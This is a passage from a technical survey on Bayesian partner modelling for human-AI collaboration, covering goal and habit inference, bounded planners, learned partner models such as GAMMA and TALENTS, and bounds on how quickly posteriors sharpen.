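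Suppose the agent uses the BPD, with α = 0.2, to represent a commuter who only wants to get home but may have a habit. This commuter would take route A three mornings in a row with a probability of 12%, compared with less than 0.2% before. The posterior probability of the bakery goal after three mornings is then only 29%, and further mornings on route A would raise it only slightly. Inferring a goal correctly can therefore depend on allowing for habits.

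A posterior over policies has the opposite problem. It can record that the commuter takes route A, but the reason affects what happens when circumstances change:

| Reason for taking route A | If the bakery closes | If the commuter learns that B is shorter | From a new starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Keeps taking A, at least at first | Keeps taking A, at least at first | Probably goes directly home |
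| Errand at the bakery | Switches to B | Keeps taking A | Goes via the bakery |
| Mistaken belief that A is shorter | Keeps taking A | Switches to B | Takes the route that seems shortest |

Psychologists use a similar test to separate habits from plans. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which rats learned to press a lever for food, and the experimenter later paired the food with illness. Moderately trained rats stopped pressing, but extensively trained rats continued. An agent that only watches the same routine in the same conditions can't tell a habit from a plan, however often it watches.

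People seem reluctant to expect others to act out of habit. Gershman and colleagues showed 264 people a map on which someone took the same route two or eight times before a shortcut opened. After two repetitions, 94% predicted that the person would take the shortcut, and after eight, 86% still did. In earlier research on virtual mazes, however, most people overlooked half of the shortcuts that became available after nine repetitions. In a second experiment by Gershman and colleagues, 51 people estimated how likely a commuter was to keep to his usual route. Their average estimate was still below 50% after 20 days, even though the question mentioned habit.

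This limits what we can conclude from the high correlations in this section. They measure agreement with observers, who mostly judged paths that researchers had designed. Baker and colleagues excluded five of their 78 food-truck scenarios from the analysis because the scenarios didn't fit the assumption of a rational agent. A model that reproduces observers' judgements may also reproduce their tendency to mistake habits for plans.

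Observers do have a concept of habit, though. When Gershman and colleagues revealed that the person had ignored the shortcut, 43% of participants explained this with words such as "habit" or "routine" after two repetitions, and 57% after eight. In the interviews and written answers analysed in *Theory of mind on demand* (2026), people inferred habits, as well as beliefs, goals and intentions, from behaviour. A model of how people understand one another should therefore include habits among its hidden variables.

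### Planners with limited foresight

Supporters of Bayesian theory of mind can reply that the problem is the assumption of a perfect planner, not the idea of explaining actions by planning. A perfect planner considers every consequence in advance, whereas people look a few steps ahead, act, and then plan again. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) build this more limited planner into their method for inferring goals in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*.

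The modelled person searches for a plan but stops after considering a random number of states, usually neither very few nor very many. The search favours a state s when the cost c(s) of reaching it, plus a rough estimate h(s, g) of the remaining distance to the goal, is low:

$$P(\text{consider } s) \;\propto\; \exp\{-[c(s)+h(s,g)]/\tau\}$$

A higher τ makes the search more random. The person follows the resulting partial plan until it ends or something unexpected happens, then searches again. The observer runs a particle filter in which each particle contains a possible goal and a partial plan. The observer extends a particle's plan only when it runs out or no longer applies, so it doesn't have to solve the whole problem for every goal in advance.

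Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested this in a maze where each key opens one door and then disappears. Someone who uses a key too early may never reach the gem they want. A perfect planner wouldn't make that mistake, so ordinary inverse planning tends to infer that the person wanted something else. In a pilot study with eight people, the correlation with human judgements was 0.89 for the new method and 0.51 for a Boltzmann model, even though the researchers had given the Boltzmann model the paths in advance.

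They also applied the method to the moves of five people who played the games. Three-quarters of the way through each attempt, the method ranked the true goal first in 79% of the maze games, which had three possible goals, and in 73% of the games in which players stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. This test is small, but it is more relevant to a collaborator than agreement with onlookers because the inferred goals are compared with the players' actual goals.

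*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) added two more kinds of mistake. The modelled person may briefly confuse the goal with a similar one, or carry out an action they didn't intend. In one example, someone trying to spell "pear" with blocks spells "paer". Observers recognised the intended word, but the Boltzmann model favoured "reap", which was fewer moves away.

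In two experiments, with 18 and 27 participants analyzed, the full model's correlations with human judgements were 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 with the blocks. Simpler models sometimes did as well or slightly better. The Boltzmann model did well with unintended actions in the maze, and with the blocks when a planning mistake took only one or two moves to undo. The more elaborate planner matters most when a mistake shapes a long series of actions or can't be undone.

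This answers part of the objection about habits, because one bad plan can now explain a whole series of poor moves, as in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*. But the modelled person draws a new search limit and searches again on the next trip. If the goal and the planner's settings stay fixed, taking the longer route yesterday still doesn't make it more probable today. To learn a habit, the agent would need a hidden variable that persists between trips, such as a mental map with one doorway missing or a tendency to reuse old plans.

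## Hypotheses learned from play or written by language models

A designer could add a hidden variable for habits to a planning model, but would have to know which habits matter. The other approaches so far also rely on the designer to supply a reward function, a list of types, or a set of goals and a planner. These choices often fit people badly. In Team Space Fortress, the agent classed most human baits as the same type, and the reward-based models of Minecraft builders were far more competent than the real builders. Instead, a system can learn the hypotheses from recorded or simulated play, or have a language model write them during the task.

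Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, argue for learning the hypotheses about a partner's policy. Recording people is too expensive to cover every way of playing. Simulated play is easier to collect, but it may not resemble human play, and a complex task has too many strategies to train a separate agent for each. A learned model can use both kinds of data and produce partners whose strategies fall between those it was trained on.

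### Learning a family of policies

The usual tool is a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), a pair of neural networks that learn together. The *encoder* reads a trajectory τ and outputs a distribution q(z | τ) over latent vectors, usually an independent bell curve for each number. The *decoder* takes a latent vector and the play so far, and outputs the probability of each action. Each latent vector therefore selects one policy, as in the approximation of the BPD, but here the policies come from examples of play. Training maximises

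$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \tau)}\Big[\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid z, \tau_{<t})\Big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

As in the variational inference for the BPD, the first term favours latent vectors that explain the player's actions, and the second keeps the estimate close to the prior. Without the second term, the encoder could map each recording to a separate region of the latent space, and a vector sampled from between those regions might produce meaningless behaviour.

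When the weight λ is 1, the objective equals the log-probability of the recorded actions minus the KL divergence of q from the exact posterior over z. Improving the encoder therefore brings q closer to the posterior that Bayes' rule gives. Once trained, the encoder can estimate a new player's latent vector in a single pass, without the repeated adjustments that variational inference needed for the BPD. The estimate is still limited by its use of independent bell curves and by the family of policies that the decoder has learned.

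### GAMMA: practising with generated partners

Liang and colleagues use the VAE mainly to generate practice partners. Their method, GAMMA, learns latent vectors of 16 numbers from 100,000 games between simulated agents. It then trains a cooperating agent by reinforcement learning, drawing a new latent vector for each episode to generate a new partner.

To make the practice partners more like people, Liang and colleagues encode recordings of human play and average the resulting latent vectors. They then draw partners from a normal distribution centred on that average instead of on zero, and fine-tune the VAE on the recordings. They call this posterior sampling, but it updates the agent's expectation about people in general, which gives it a better prior for the next person but no information about that person in particular. The new distribution has the same spread as the old one, however much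 the recorded players differed from one another.

In the main experiment, 80 people recruited online played one-minute games of Overcooked with nine agents. The games used two layouts, Counter Circuit and the new Multi-strategy Counter, which adds tomato soup and lets a wrong ingredient ruin the dish. The agents' practice partners came from human recordings or from three simulated populations. FCP saves agents at several stages of training, MEP also rewards variety, and CoMeDi favours agents that coordinate poorly with one another. The table compares agents that practised with these partners directly and agents that practised with partners GAMMA generated from them.

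| Source of practice partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, GAMMA | Multi-strategy, direct | Multi-strategy, GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| MEP | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Human recordings | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| MEP and human recordings | – | 91.1 | – | 93.1 |

GAMMA raised the average score in seven of the eight direct comparisons, although the gain for MEP on Counter Circuit was not significant. The agent that combined simulated and human data did best on both layouts. It scored 20% more than the strongest agent without GAMMA on Counter Circuit and 9% more on Multi-strategy Counter, but the 9% difference was not significant (p = 0.426). The paper's text gives gains of 60% and 43%, which don't match these scores.

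A learned family of partners leaves out behavior that is missing from its training data. GAMMA couldn't generate a partner who made tomato soup because the CoMeDi agents it was trained on never learned to make it.

Players noticed some of the GAMMA agents adapting to them. One person started leaving onions on the counter to save time and saw the agent do the same. But these agents don't use the encoder during play. Liang and colleagues tried giving the agent an inferred latent vector, and it learned faster at first. Its scores later fell because it overfitted to the encoder, and they left this version out of the main experiments. Those experiments therefore support training with learned partners but don't test explicit inference about an individual.

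### TALENTS: dividing the latent space into types

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) use latent vectors during play in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*. Their system, TALENTS, trains a VAE on games between simulated agents, some of which earned extra reward for particular jobs, such as boiling rice or washing dishes. The encoder maps a recent stretch of play to a latent vector, which the decoder uses to predict the player's next few high-level actions, such as picking up a plate.

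The k-means algorithm then groups nearby latent vectors into clusters, and a measure of how well the clusters separate determines their number. The result is another finite library of types. The designers don't have to write the types by hand, but they influence them by choosing which jobs to reward.

The cooperating agent practises with partners drawn from each cluster and receives the cluster as an input. For each cluster, it learns to make some of its own actions more probable and others less. With a new partner, it starts with equal weights on all clusters. At each step it draws a latent vector z_c from every cluster c and uses the partner's actual action a to update the weights:

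$$w_c \;\propto\; w_c\; p(a \mid z_c, o)^{\eta}$$

Here o is the current observation, and η sets how strongly each action counts. If η is 1 and every cluster contains only one latent vector, this is Bayes' rule. In TALENTS, however, η need not be 1. After each update, TALENTS also spreads a little weight evenly across the clusters so that it can follow a partner who changes. It draws new latent vectors at every step, while exact Bayesian inference would assume one vector for the whole game, so within a cluster it may treat two habits that go together in one person as unrelated. The agent acts only on the cluster with the highest weight, ignoring its uncertainty about which cluster fits the partner.

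Li and colleagues tested TALENTS in a harder version of Overcooked with two recipes, expiring orders and food that can burn. They compared it with GAMMA and with a plain best response, which is a single policy trained to do well with the whole population. The partners were 12 simulated agents that were new to all the tested agents.

| Agent | Open | Hallway | Forced Coordination | Ring | Average |
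|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TALENTS | 461.0 | 688.5 | 28.3 | 547.2 | 431.3 |
| GAMMA | 418.4 | 376.8 | 41.1 | 454.5 | 322.7 |
| Plain best response | 387.0 | 231.7 | 69.7 | 90.3 | 194.7 |

TALENTS scored highest on three layouts, but the plain best response scored more than twice as high as TALENTS on Forced Coordination. Li and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that this layout requires a rigid division of jobs, so preparing for a wide range of partners, including unhelpful ones, may have made TALENTS less reliable in its own role. Their explanation would fit the idea of a coverage set, because identifying the partner helps little if nearly all partners call for the same response.

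In the human study, 119 people each played three four-minute rounds, one with each agent, on the open, hallway or Forced Coordination layout. Team scores differed significantly between the agents (F(2,166) = 5.76, p = .003), and TALENTS scored higher than both other agents in follow-up tests. People rated it as more fluent and trustworthy than the plain best response. The reported test combines the three layouts, so it doesn't show whether the weakness on Forced Coordination also appeared with people. TALENTS and GAMMA also trained differently, so inference during play may not account for all of the difference between them.

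### Memory as an implicit posterior

The GAMMA agents could adapt without an encoder because they were *recurrent* networks. A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, its memory, from one step to the next and revises it after each observation. Like the BPD's transformer, it can learn to update without calculating a posterior, but it is trained to earn high returns with many different partners rather than to predict accurately. If perfectly trained, it would act as if it had computed the posterior, even if nothing in its memory looked like a probability.

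*Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) compared this implicit approach with an explicit one. Its system, MeLIBA, has a recurrent encoder that outputs a mean and a spread for two sets of latent variables, one for the partner's permanent character and one for a state of mind that can change during the game. The encoder learns by predicting the partner's future actions, and each posterior becomes the prior for the next step. The policy receives the spreads as well as the means, so it can account for its uncertainty.

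They first used the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the one who goes straight earns 8 and the one who swerves earns nothing. If both swerve, each earns 1, and if neither does, each loses 1. The simulated partner swerves only after the agent has swerved once, twice or three times in a row, depending on the partner's type. The best plan is to swerve until the partner does, which reveals its type, and then go straight whenever it is about to swerve.

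MeLIBA learned this plan with just two latent numbers. One distinguished the three types of partner, and the other corresponded to the number of swerves. RL², which has recurrent memory but no explicit posterior, also learned the plan. A third method performed poorly. It gave the policy a random draw from the posterior instead of the whole distribution, but it also had a simpler model of the partner.

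The implicit method, RL², did worse than MeLIBA in Treasure Hunt, where two players carry coloured coins to matching banks. Some partners collect only one colour and others alternate, so the agent should concentrate on the coins its partner will leave. MeLIBA scored 10.1, RL² scored 7.7, and a policy that couldn't adapt scored 1.3. Zintgraf and colleagues could identify the partner's type accurately from MeLIBA's latent variables but less accurately from RL²'s memory. They argue that the rewards in this game carry little information about the partner's type, whereas predicting the partner's actions trains the network to recognise it. A recurrent memory can in principle hold all the information in a posterior, but training for reward alone may not teach the network to store it.

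More recent agents still use implicit inference. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, train a recurrent "manager" to choose among five or six skills according to how the game has gone. A second network then carries out the chosen skill z until a learned rule ends it. To stop all the skills from becoming alike, this second network earns an extra reward:

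$$r(s, z) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s, z)\,\|\,\bar{\pi}(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

The policy with the bar is the average over skills, so the reward is high when the chosen skill leads to actions that are unlikely under that average. This reward depends only on the agent's own actions, so any match between skills and partners has to come from the team's reward, which trains the manager to choose skills that work. The manager's probabilities therefore reflect which skill is likely to bring a high team reward and aren't a posterior over partners. These probabilities may be enough for teamwork, since different partners can share a best response.

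In tests with 24 people, the agent scored higher on average than an earlier hierarchical method on all five Overcooked layouts, for example 60 against 46 on Coordination Ring and 198 against 136 on Asymmetric Advantages. Ahmad and colleagues report no significance test for these differences.

### Hypotheses in words

The learned models above fix their range of hypotheses before the agent meets its partner, but a language model can add new ones during the game. In *Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), the agent gives a language model a record of the game and asks it to describe the partner's strategy in words. The agent also shows the model the best earlier hypotheses, which the model can refine.

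The language model then predicts the partner's next behaviour under each hypothesis separately. The hypothesis earns r = 1 for a correct prediction and r = −1 for a wrong one, which updates its score V:

$$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V)$$

The agent plans around the highest-scoring hypothesis if its score is above 0.7, and otherwise around the newest one. It keeps testing the five best earlier hypotheses and drops the rest.

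These scores are a running average of recent accuracy, not a posterior. A hypothesis that starts at zero passes the threshold after four correct predictions in a row. But one with a perfect record falls from 1 to 0.4 after a single mistake, whereas in a Bayesian update a long record would usually outweigh one wrong prediction. If a partner acts unpredictably a fifth of the time, a correct description of their strategy would average only about 0.6. The scores also don't sum to 1 or account for how confident each prediction was. Weighting recent predictions heavily does help when the partner changes strategy.

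Cross and colleagues tested the agent with programmed partners, including three in a cooking game where each player's side of the kitchen suits different jobs. The agent scored 628 with a skilled partner, compared with 403 for the best rival. Its lead was much smaller with a semi-skilled partner (499 against 456) and an unhelpful one (427 against 398). In a version of rock-paper-scissors, the agent did better when it kept and tested earlier hypotheses than when it used only the latest. Without this testing, GPT-4 guessed the right strategy only sometimes.

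### Partners as programs

A program can be run directly to make predictions, whereas a description in words needs a language model to interpret it at every step. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, argue that many everyday routines resemble scripts. For example, an agent that knows people wait for the green light and then walk can predict what someone will do at a crossing without knowing where the person is going. A program can also store information between steps, such as which way someone is patrolling, so it can represent a persistent habit.

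Their method, ROTE, asks a language model for 30 Python programs that might explain the actions so far. Each program λ predicts a single action, and ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others. It then weights the programs by

$$P(\lambda \mid h) \;\propto\; p_{\mathrm{LM}}(\lambda \mid h)\prod_{t}p(a_t \mid o_t, \lambda)$$

where h is the history of observations o and actions a. With six possible actions and ε = 0.1, a program that predicts an action correctly gains 45 to 1 on one that doesn't. ROTE replaces a program outright only if it gets none of 20 steps right, and otherwise lets its weight shrink.

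This looks like Bayes' rule, but the first factor isn't a true prior. The language model has already seen the history when it writes the program, so the same actions count twice. Suppose two programs were equally probable beforehand and the actions are nine times as likely under the first. A language model that accounted for the actions perfectly would already favour the first program by 9 to 1, and multiplying by the likelihood would raise the odds to 81 to 1. Real language models don't update perfectly, so the size of the error is unknown, but ROTE is likely to be overconfident.

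*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026), which is not about partners, avoids this by setting the prior before any data arrive. It then approximates the posterior with a weighted sample of programs. It also notes that a language model assigns probabilities to program texts, and that programs with different texts may behave identically. A simpler baseline in *RevengeBench* (2026), a test of recovering hidden policies as code, generates five candidate programs and scores them by their fit to the observed behaviour, with a small penalty for length. It keeps only the best program, so it gives no measure of uncertainty.

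Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world where players patrol or move coloured blocks. Predicting ten steps ahead, its best version was right 52% of the time for scripted agents and 33% for people. Asking a language model directly for the next action was right at most 34% and 18% of the time, respectively, and random guessing among the six actions would be right about 17% of the time. Programs that ROTE inferred in one room also predicted the same agent's behaviour in another room better than rival methods did.

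ROTE predicted the next action about as accurately as people who watched the same players. It did better than they did on some repetitive routines, but worse on goal-directed tasks such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. However, the ten players were acting out scripts written by the researchers, so the results show that ROTE can recover a script from imperfect human performance, but are weak evidence that people follow scripts when left to themselves. ROTE only predicts actions, and Jha and colleagues did not test it as a teammate.

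*Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms* (2026) offers some evidence from strategies that people developed themselves. Pairs of people had to coordinate their choices of spots, and a language model wrote programs for their strategies, using human annotators' programs as examples. The model's programs had an average consistency with the pairs' choices of 0.36 in the first block of the task and 0.61 in the second, slightly better than the annotators' programs.

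An agent can also use a language model for planning and leave the inference to an ordinary Bayesian update. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), the hypotheses are the skills the partner might be carrying out. The prior comes from how often the partner has completed each skill earlier in the episode, with a small constant added to every count so that no skill has a prior of zero. If there are two skills, the constant is 1, and the partner has fetched onions three times and a dish once, the prior for onions is 4/6. The likelihood comes from the partner's recent actions, and the agent interrupts its own plan when those actions conflict with its estimate. The resulting estimate is closer to a true posterior than the scores in *Hypothetical Minds*, and the agent can learn that a partner favours certain skills. But the agent uses its own way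 of carrying out each skill to calculate the likelihood, so it may misread a partner who carries out the same skill differently.

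## How quickly the posterior sharpens

An agent can adapt to its partner only as fast as the partner's actions distinguish between the agent's hypotheses, regardless of where those hypotheses come from. A standard game of Overcooked lasts about a minute, so an inference that needs an hour of play is too slow to be useful during the game.

### Evidence per action

Let π* be the partner's actual policy and π′ a rival hypothesis. Taking logarithms turns the product in the update rule into a sum:

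$$\log\frac{P(\pi^* \mid s_1,a_1,\ldots,s_t,a_t)}{P(\pi' \mid s_1,a_1,\ldots,s_t,a_t)} = \log\frac{P(\pi^*)}{P(\pi')} + \sum_{k=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi^*(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi'(a_k \mid s_k)}$$

The partner draws each action from π*, so the average value of each term in the sum is the KL divergence between the two policies in that state. Grouping the terms by state gives the expected gain in log odds after t actions:

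$$\sum_{s} N_t(s)\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi'(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

Here N_t(s) is the expected number of times the partner acts in state s. A state where both policies act the same way contributes nothing, no matter how often the partner visits it.

The number of choices the agent must watch is roughly the log odds it still needs to gain divided by the average gain per choice. The table gives this estimate for a partner who repeatedly chooses between routes A and B. The agent starts with even odds and wants to reach 99 to 1, a gain of 4.6 nats (units of natural logarithm).

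| Partner's true chance of A | Rival hypothesis | Nats per choice | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1.76 | 3 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.37 | 13 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.51 | 9 |
| 90% | 70% | 0.12 | 40 |
| 90% | 89% | 0.0005 | about 8,750 |

It takes fewer choices to recognise a collaborator who picks between A and B by coin flip than one who picks A 90% of the time. Each A multiplies the odds in favour of the 90% habit by only 1.8, while each B divides them by five, and a collaborator who flips a coin soon produces several Bs.

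These are averages, and individual partners vary widely. A partner with a 90% habit has a 43% chance of choosing A eight times in a row, which is enough for the odds favoring the habit over a coin flip to reach 99 to 1. One early B delays this to the twelfth choice, and two delay it to the sixteenth.

The number of choices needed also depends on the starting odds. If the true policy is one of ten equally probable types and the other nine all predict a coin flip, the agent needs 19 choices, compared with 13 from an even start. If the odds start at 99 to 1 against the true policy, it needs 25. Cautious updating also requires more choices. The softened rule in Barrett and colleagues' PLASTIC, with η at its maximum of 0.5, gains only 0.18 nats per choice in this example, so it takes about 25 choices from an even start.

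In a kitchen, most actions don't involve a choice between habits. If one action in ten does, the 13 choices are spread over about 125 actions. Carroll and colleagues' recordings have about 1,200 steps in three minutes, so 125 actions take about 19 seconds. But most of the recorded actions were "stay", and a player who often stands still may take longer to show a habit.

Chance can also mislead the agent. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) relies on an inequality that limits this risk. In a game of any length, the chance that a rival policy's likelihood ever reaches 99 times that of the true policy is at most 1 in 99. An agent that starts with even odds between the true policy and one rival will therefore seldom become 99% sure of the rival.

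### Predicting well before identifying

An agent that can't tell a 90% habit from an 89% habit loses very little, since either hypothesis predicts the next action almost as well as possible. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) gives the general result in terms of *excess log loss*, the extra log-probability an agent would have given to the partner's actions if it had known the true policy.

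The argument is short. Let w be the prior probability of the true policy. The agent's probability for any sequence of actions is a weighted sum over all its hypotheses, and the true policy's share of that sum is w times the true probability. The agent's probability is therefore at least w times the true one. Taking logarithms and averaging gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{t}\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s_k)\,\|\,\hat{p}_k\big)\Big] \;\le\; \ln\frac{1}{w}$$

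where p̂_k is the agent's prediction for the partner's kth action. With ten equally probable types, the expected total is at most 2.3 nats, even if the game never ends. On average, then, the agent can make no more than 23 predictions with an error above 0.1 nats. A library of a thousand equally probable types raises the limit only to 6.9 nats. For prediction, extra types cost little evidence, although each one adds computation.

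The limit applies to the average over many games, and a few unlucky games can be much worse. Suppose one hypothesis is a coin flip, the other is "always A", and the partner does flip a coin. About one time in a thousand, the first ten choices will all be A. The odds are then 1,024 to 1 in favour of "always A", and the agent gives B a probability of only 0.0005. The expected error on the next choice is 3.1 nats, although the average total for a whole game is at most 0.69. Lattimore and colleagues use this pair of hypotheses to show that their limit for unlucky games is close to the best possible. For ten equally probable types, that limit is 78 nats for the whole game, with 95% probability. A designer can avoid the worst of these errors by making sure no type gives any action a probability of 0 or 1.

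An agent can't calculate its prediction error without knowing the true policy, so Lattimore and colleagues bound the error using the *expected information gain*, which the agent can calculate. The gain is the KL divergence of each hypothesis's prediction from the agent's own, averaged over the posterior. With ten equally probable types, there is a 95% chance that the error never exceeds 200 times the gain. This guarantee is weak, but the gain is still informative because it is close to zero when all the plausible types predict the same action and large when they disagree.

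### The price of considering every policy

A continuous prior gives no single policy a positive probability, so ln(1/w) is infinite. Hutter replaces w with the prior probability of a small region around the truth. After t observations, an agent can typically estimate a parameter to within about 1/√t. With d parameters, the region that still fits the data shrinks in proportion to t^(−d/2), and the limit on the expected total error becomes approximately

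$$\ln\frac{1}{w(\theta^*)} + \frac{d}{2}\ln\frac{t}{2\pi} + \frac{1}{2}\ln\det J(\theta^*)$$

Here w(θ*) is the prior density at the true parameters, and J, the Fisher information, measures how strongly the action probabilities depend on them. The total now grows without limit, but multiplying the number of observations by ten adds only 1.15 nats per parameter. The average error per action still falls towards zero.

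Learning a parameter also slows identification. In *E-Values, Bayes Risk, Dual Role of Markov's Inequality* (2026), the expected evidence for a hypothesis with d unknown parameters grows at the usual KL rate, minus (d/2) log n after n observations. Suppose a partner has chosen A twelve times and B once. The data favor a hypothesis that the partner chooses A 90% of the time over the coin flip by 231 to 1. If the hypothesis instead gives A a fixed but unknown chance, with every value equally probable at first, the ratio is only 45 to 1.

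For a single junction, this loss is small. In the earlier example, the BPD initially gave route A a probability of 0.20. If the commuter always takes A, the BPD's log loss is 1.60 nats on the first morning, 0.35 on the second and 0.16 on the third.

In a kitchen with six possible actions, an unrestricted policy has five free parameters in every state, because the action probabilities must sum to one. If the prior treats the states as independent, the agent learns nothing about a state until the partner has acted there. Suppose a cook can turn either way at each of 20 places around a counter. If the prior allows only "always clockwise" and "always anticlockwise", with equal probability, the first turn reveals all the others, and the agent's total log loss is 0.69 nats. If the prior treats each place as a separate coin toss, the log loss is 0.69 nats at every place, or 13.9 in total, and the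 agent predicts the twentieth turn no better than the first.

With a prior over all policies, the posterior can therefore sharpen quickly only if the prior makes actions in one state informative about actions in others. The Boltzmann policy distribution (BPD) does this by weighting policies according to their expected return. Laidlaw and Dragan measured how much an action at one time reveals about an action at another. They found that it reveals nothing under Boltzmann rationality but some information under the BPD, and more when the concentration α is lower, because each policy then acts more consistently.

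The (d/2) ln t formula can't predict how fast the BPD approximation learns, because it is accurate only when observations greatly outnumber parameters. For a latent vector of 1,000 numbers and a recording of 1,200 steps, the formula's main term is about 2,600 nats, which is more than the 2,150 nats lost by guessing at random among six actions. The BPD's learning speed therefore has to be measured experimentally.

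### Convergence without certainty about the type

A limit on total error doesn't determine when the errors occur. A type that behaves differently only after an unusual event may cause no error for an hour and then a large one. The limit also doesn't directly cover long-range forecasts, which an agent needs to plan several steps ahead.

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem concerns the whole future. In the version that Albrecht and colleagues proved for games with changing states, the conditions are those given in the first section: a fixed type that is on the agent's list, and a positive prior on every type. With the product posterior, for any tolerance ε, however small, there is then a time after which

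$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat{P}(F \mid H) \;\le\; P^*(F \mid H) \;\le\; (1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{P}(F \mid H)$$

H is the history so far, F is any future course of play with positive true probability, and P̂ and P* are the agent's probability and the true probability of that future. Kalai and Lehrer's condition on the prior was *absolute continuity*, which roughly means that the agent gives positive probability to everything that could really happen. A positive prior on the true type is enough for this, by the same argument used to bound the log loss. Albrecht and colleagues extended the theorem by treating the environment as an extra player whose moves decide how the state changes.

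The theorem doesn't say when the forecasts become accurate or guarantee that the agent will identify the type. In the earlier example, where the partner may respond to the agent's D by switching to D for good, the KL divergence shows how little evidence the agent can get. If the probability of a switch is 0.1, each D from the agent gives 0.37 nats of evidence on average, and the switch comes after an average of ten. The total is 3.7 nats, enough to turn even odds into about 40 to 1. If the probability is 0.5, each D gives 0.51 nats, but the switch comes after an average of only two, so the total is about 1 nat, which turns even odds into less than 3 to 1. The agent gets no more evidence after the switch, so it will never be sure which type it met.

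### Measured speeds, and why the prior still matters

Albrecht and colleagues measured the speed of inference in 78 repeated games. In each, two players choose between two actions, and each player ranks the four possible outcomes from 1 to 4. The agent used HBA with ten types, one of which was the partner's true type. Some types were strategies for steering play towards a particular sequence of actions. Others were decision trees or small neural networks produced by evolutionary algorithms.

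The agent often learned the true type in three to five rounds, and in most cases in under 20. Three to five rounds is about as fast as one could hope for, since ten types shrink to one in 3.3 rounds if no type acts randomly and each round rules out half of those remaining. But these partners were programs, and the agent's list always included the true type.

Even with learning this fast, the choice of prior can significantly change payoffs over the long run. Albrecht and colleagues compared ten ways of setting the prior and found this effect in every class of games, types and opponents they tested. Their games lasted 100 rounds against a randomly generated type and 10,000 rounds against programs that learn how the agent plays.

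The prior affects the agent's first moves, and those moves affect how the partner behaves afterwards. This can have lasting effects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5. Suppose the partner either always cooperates or cooperates until the agent defects once and then defects for good. If the agent looks at least two rounds ahead, it defects in the first round when it gives the unconditional cooperator a probability above 50%, and cooperates when that probability is below 50%. Against the unforgiving partner, an agent that defects first gets 5 points once and 1 point per round from then on. It knows its partner's type after the second round, but it can't undo its first move. An agent that cooperates gets 3 points per round and never learns its partner's type.

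Looking further ahead can make the prior matter more or less. In this example, an agent that looks only one round ahead defects whatever its prior, and the prior starts to matter when it looks two rounds ahead. With a more forgiving partner, an agent that looks far enough ahead can recognise a bad start and improve play from there, so the prior matters less. Albrecht and colleagues observed both effects.

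One prior gave more weight to types against which the agent could earn a high payoff in the first five rounds, and this consistently raised the agent's own payoffs. Another gave more weight to types that would themselves do well, which consistently raised the partner's payoffs, the joint total and the fairness of the result. Neither prior contained information about the partner's true type. Concentrating probability on a random half of the types had no consistent effect, so the benefit didn't come simply from having fewer types to consider. Albrecht and colleagues compare the effect to optimism, in that the agent starts by acting as if its partner were promising and quickly corrects itself if the partner isn't.

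This evidence is experimental and has little theory behind it. Four of the priors came from a linear program that also gives a limit on the agent's expected loss. *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs* (2019), a separate paper on the same experiments, notes that this limit may be wrong because the program simplifies how HBA reasons. It also leaves open whether good priors can be computed efficiently with useful guarantees.

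Hutter does prove a guarantee for decisions, but it only covers an agent whose bets don't affect what happens next. Suppose each bet loses between 0 and 1, and an agent that knew the true policy would lose 100 in total. An agent with ten equally probable types would then expect to lose at most 148. Because a collaborator's actions change what the partner does next, a brief mistake can increase its loss far more than the log-loss limit would suggest.

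Experiments with richer tasks measure speed less finely. In their apple-picking grid, Laidlaw and Dragan show the BPD's posterior after zero, two and six of the person's actions. After six, it predicts the direction of later trips. For real Overcooked players, they average the BPD's accuracy over whole recordings of about three minutes, so the results show that useful adaptation happens within three minutes but not how much happens in the first 20 seconds. The soccer and household experiments described earlier measured learning game by game and task by task.

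### Actions that reveal the partner's policy

The expected evidence depends on which states the partner visits, and the agent's actions influence that. Suppose the partner in the earlier kitchen example is an onion specialist, who fetches onions in 80% of rounds, and the agent has to rule out a gap filler, who takes the job the agent left in 90% of rounds. If the agent always carries dishes, the gap filler behaves almost identically to the specialist, and each round provides an average of only 0.04 nats of evidence. Reaching odds of 99 to 1 from even odds would take about 104 rounds. If the agent always fetches onions, each round provides an average of 1.36 nats, and four rounds are enough.

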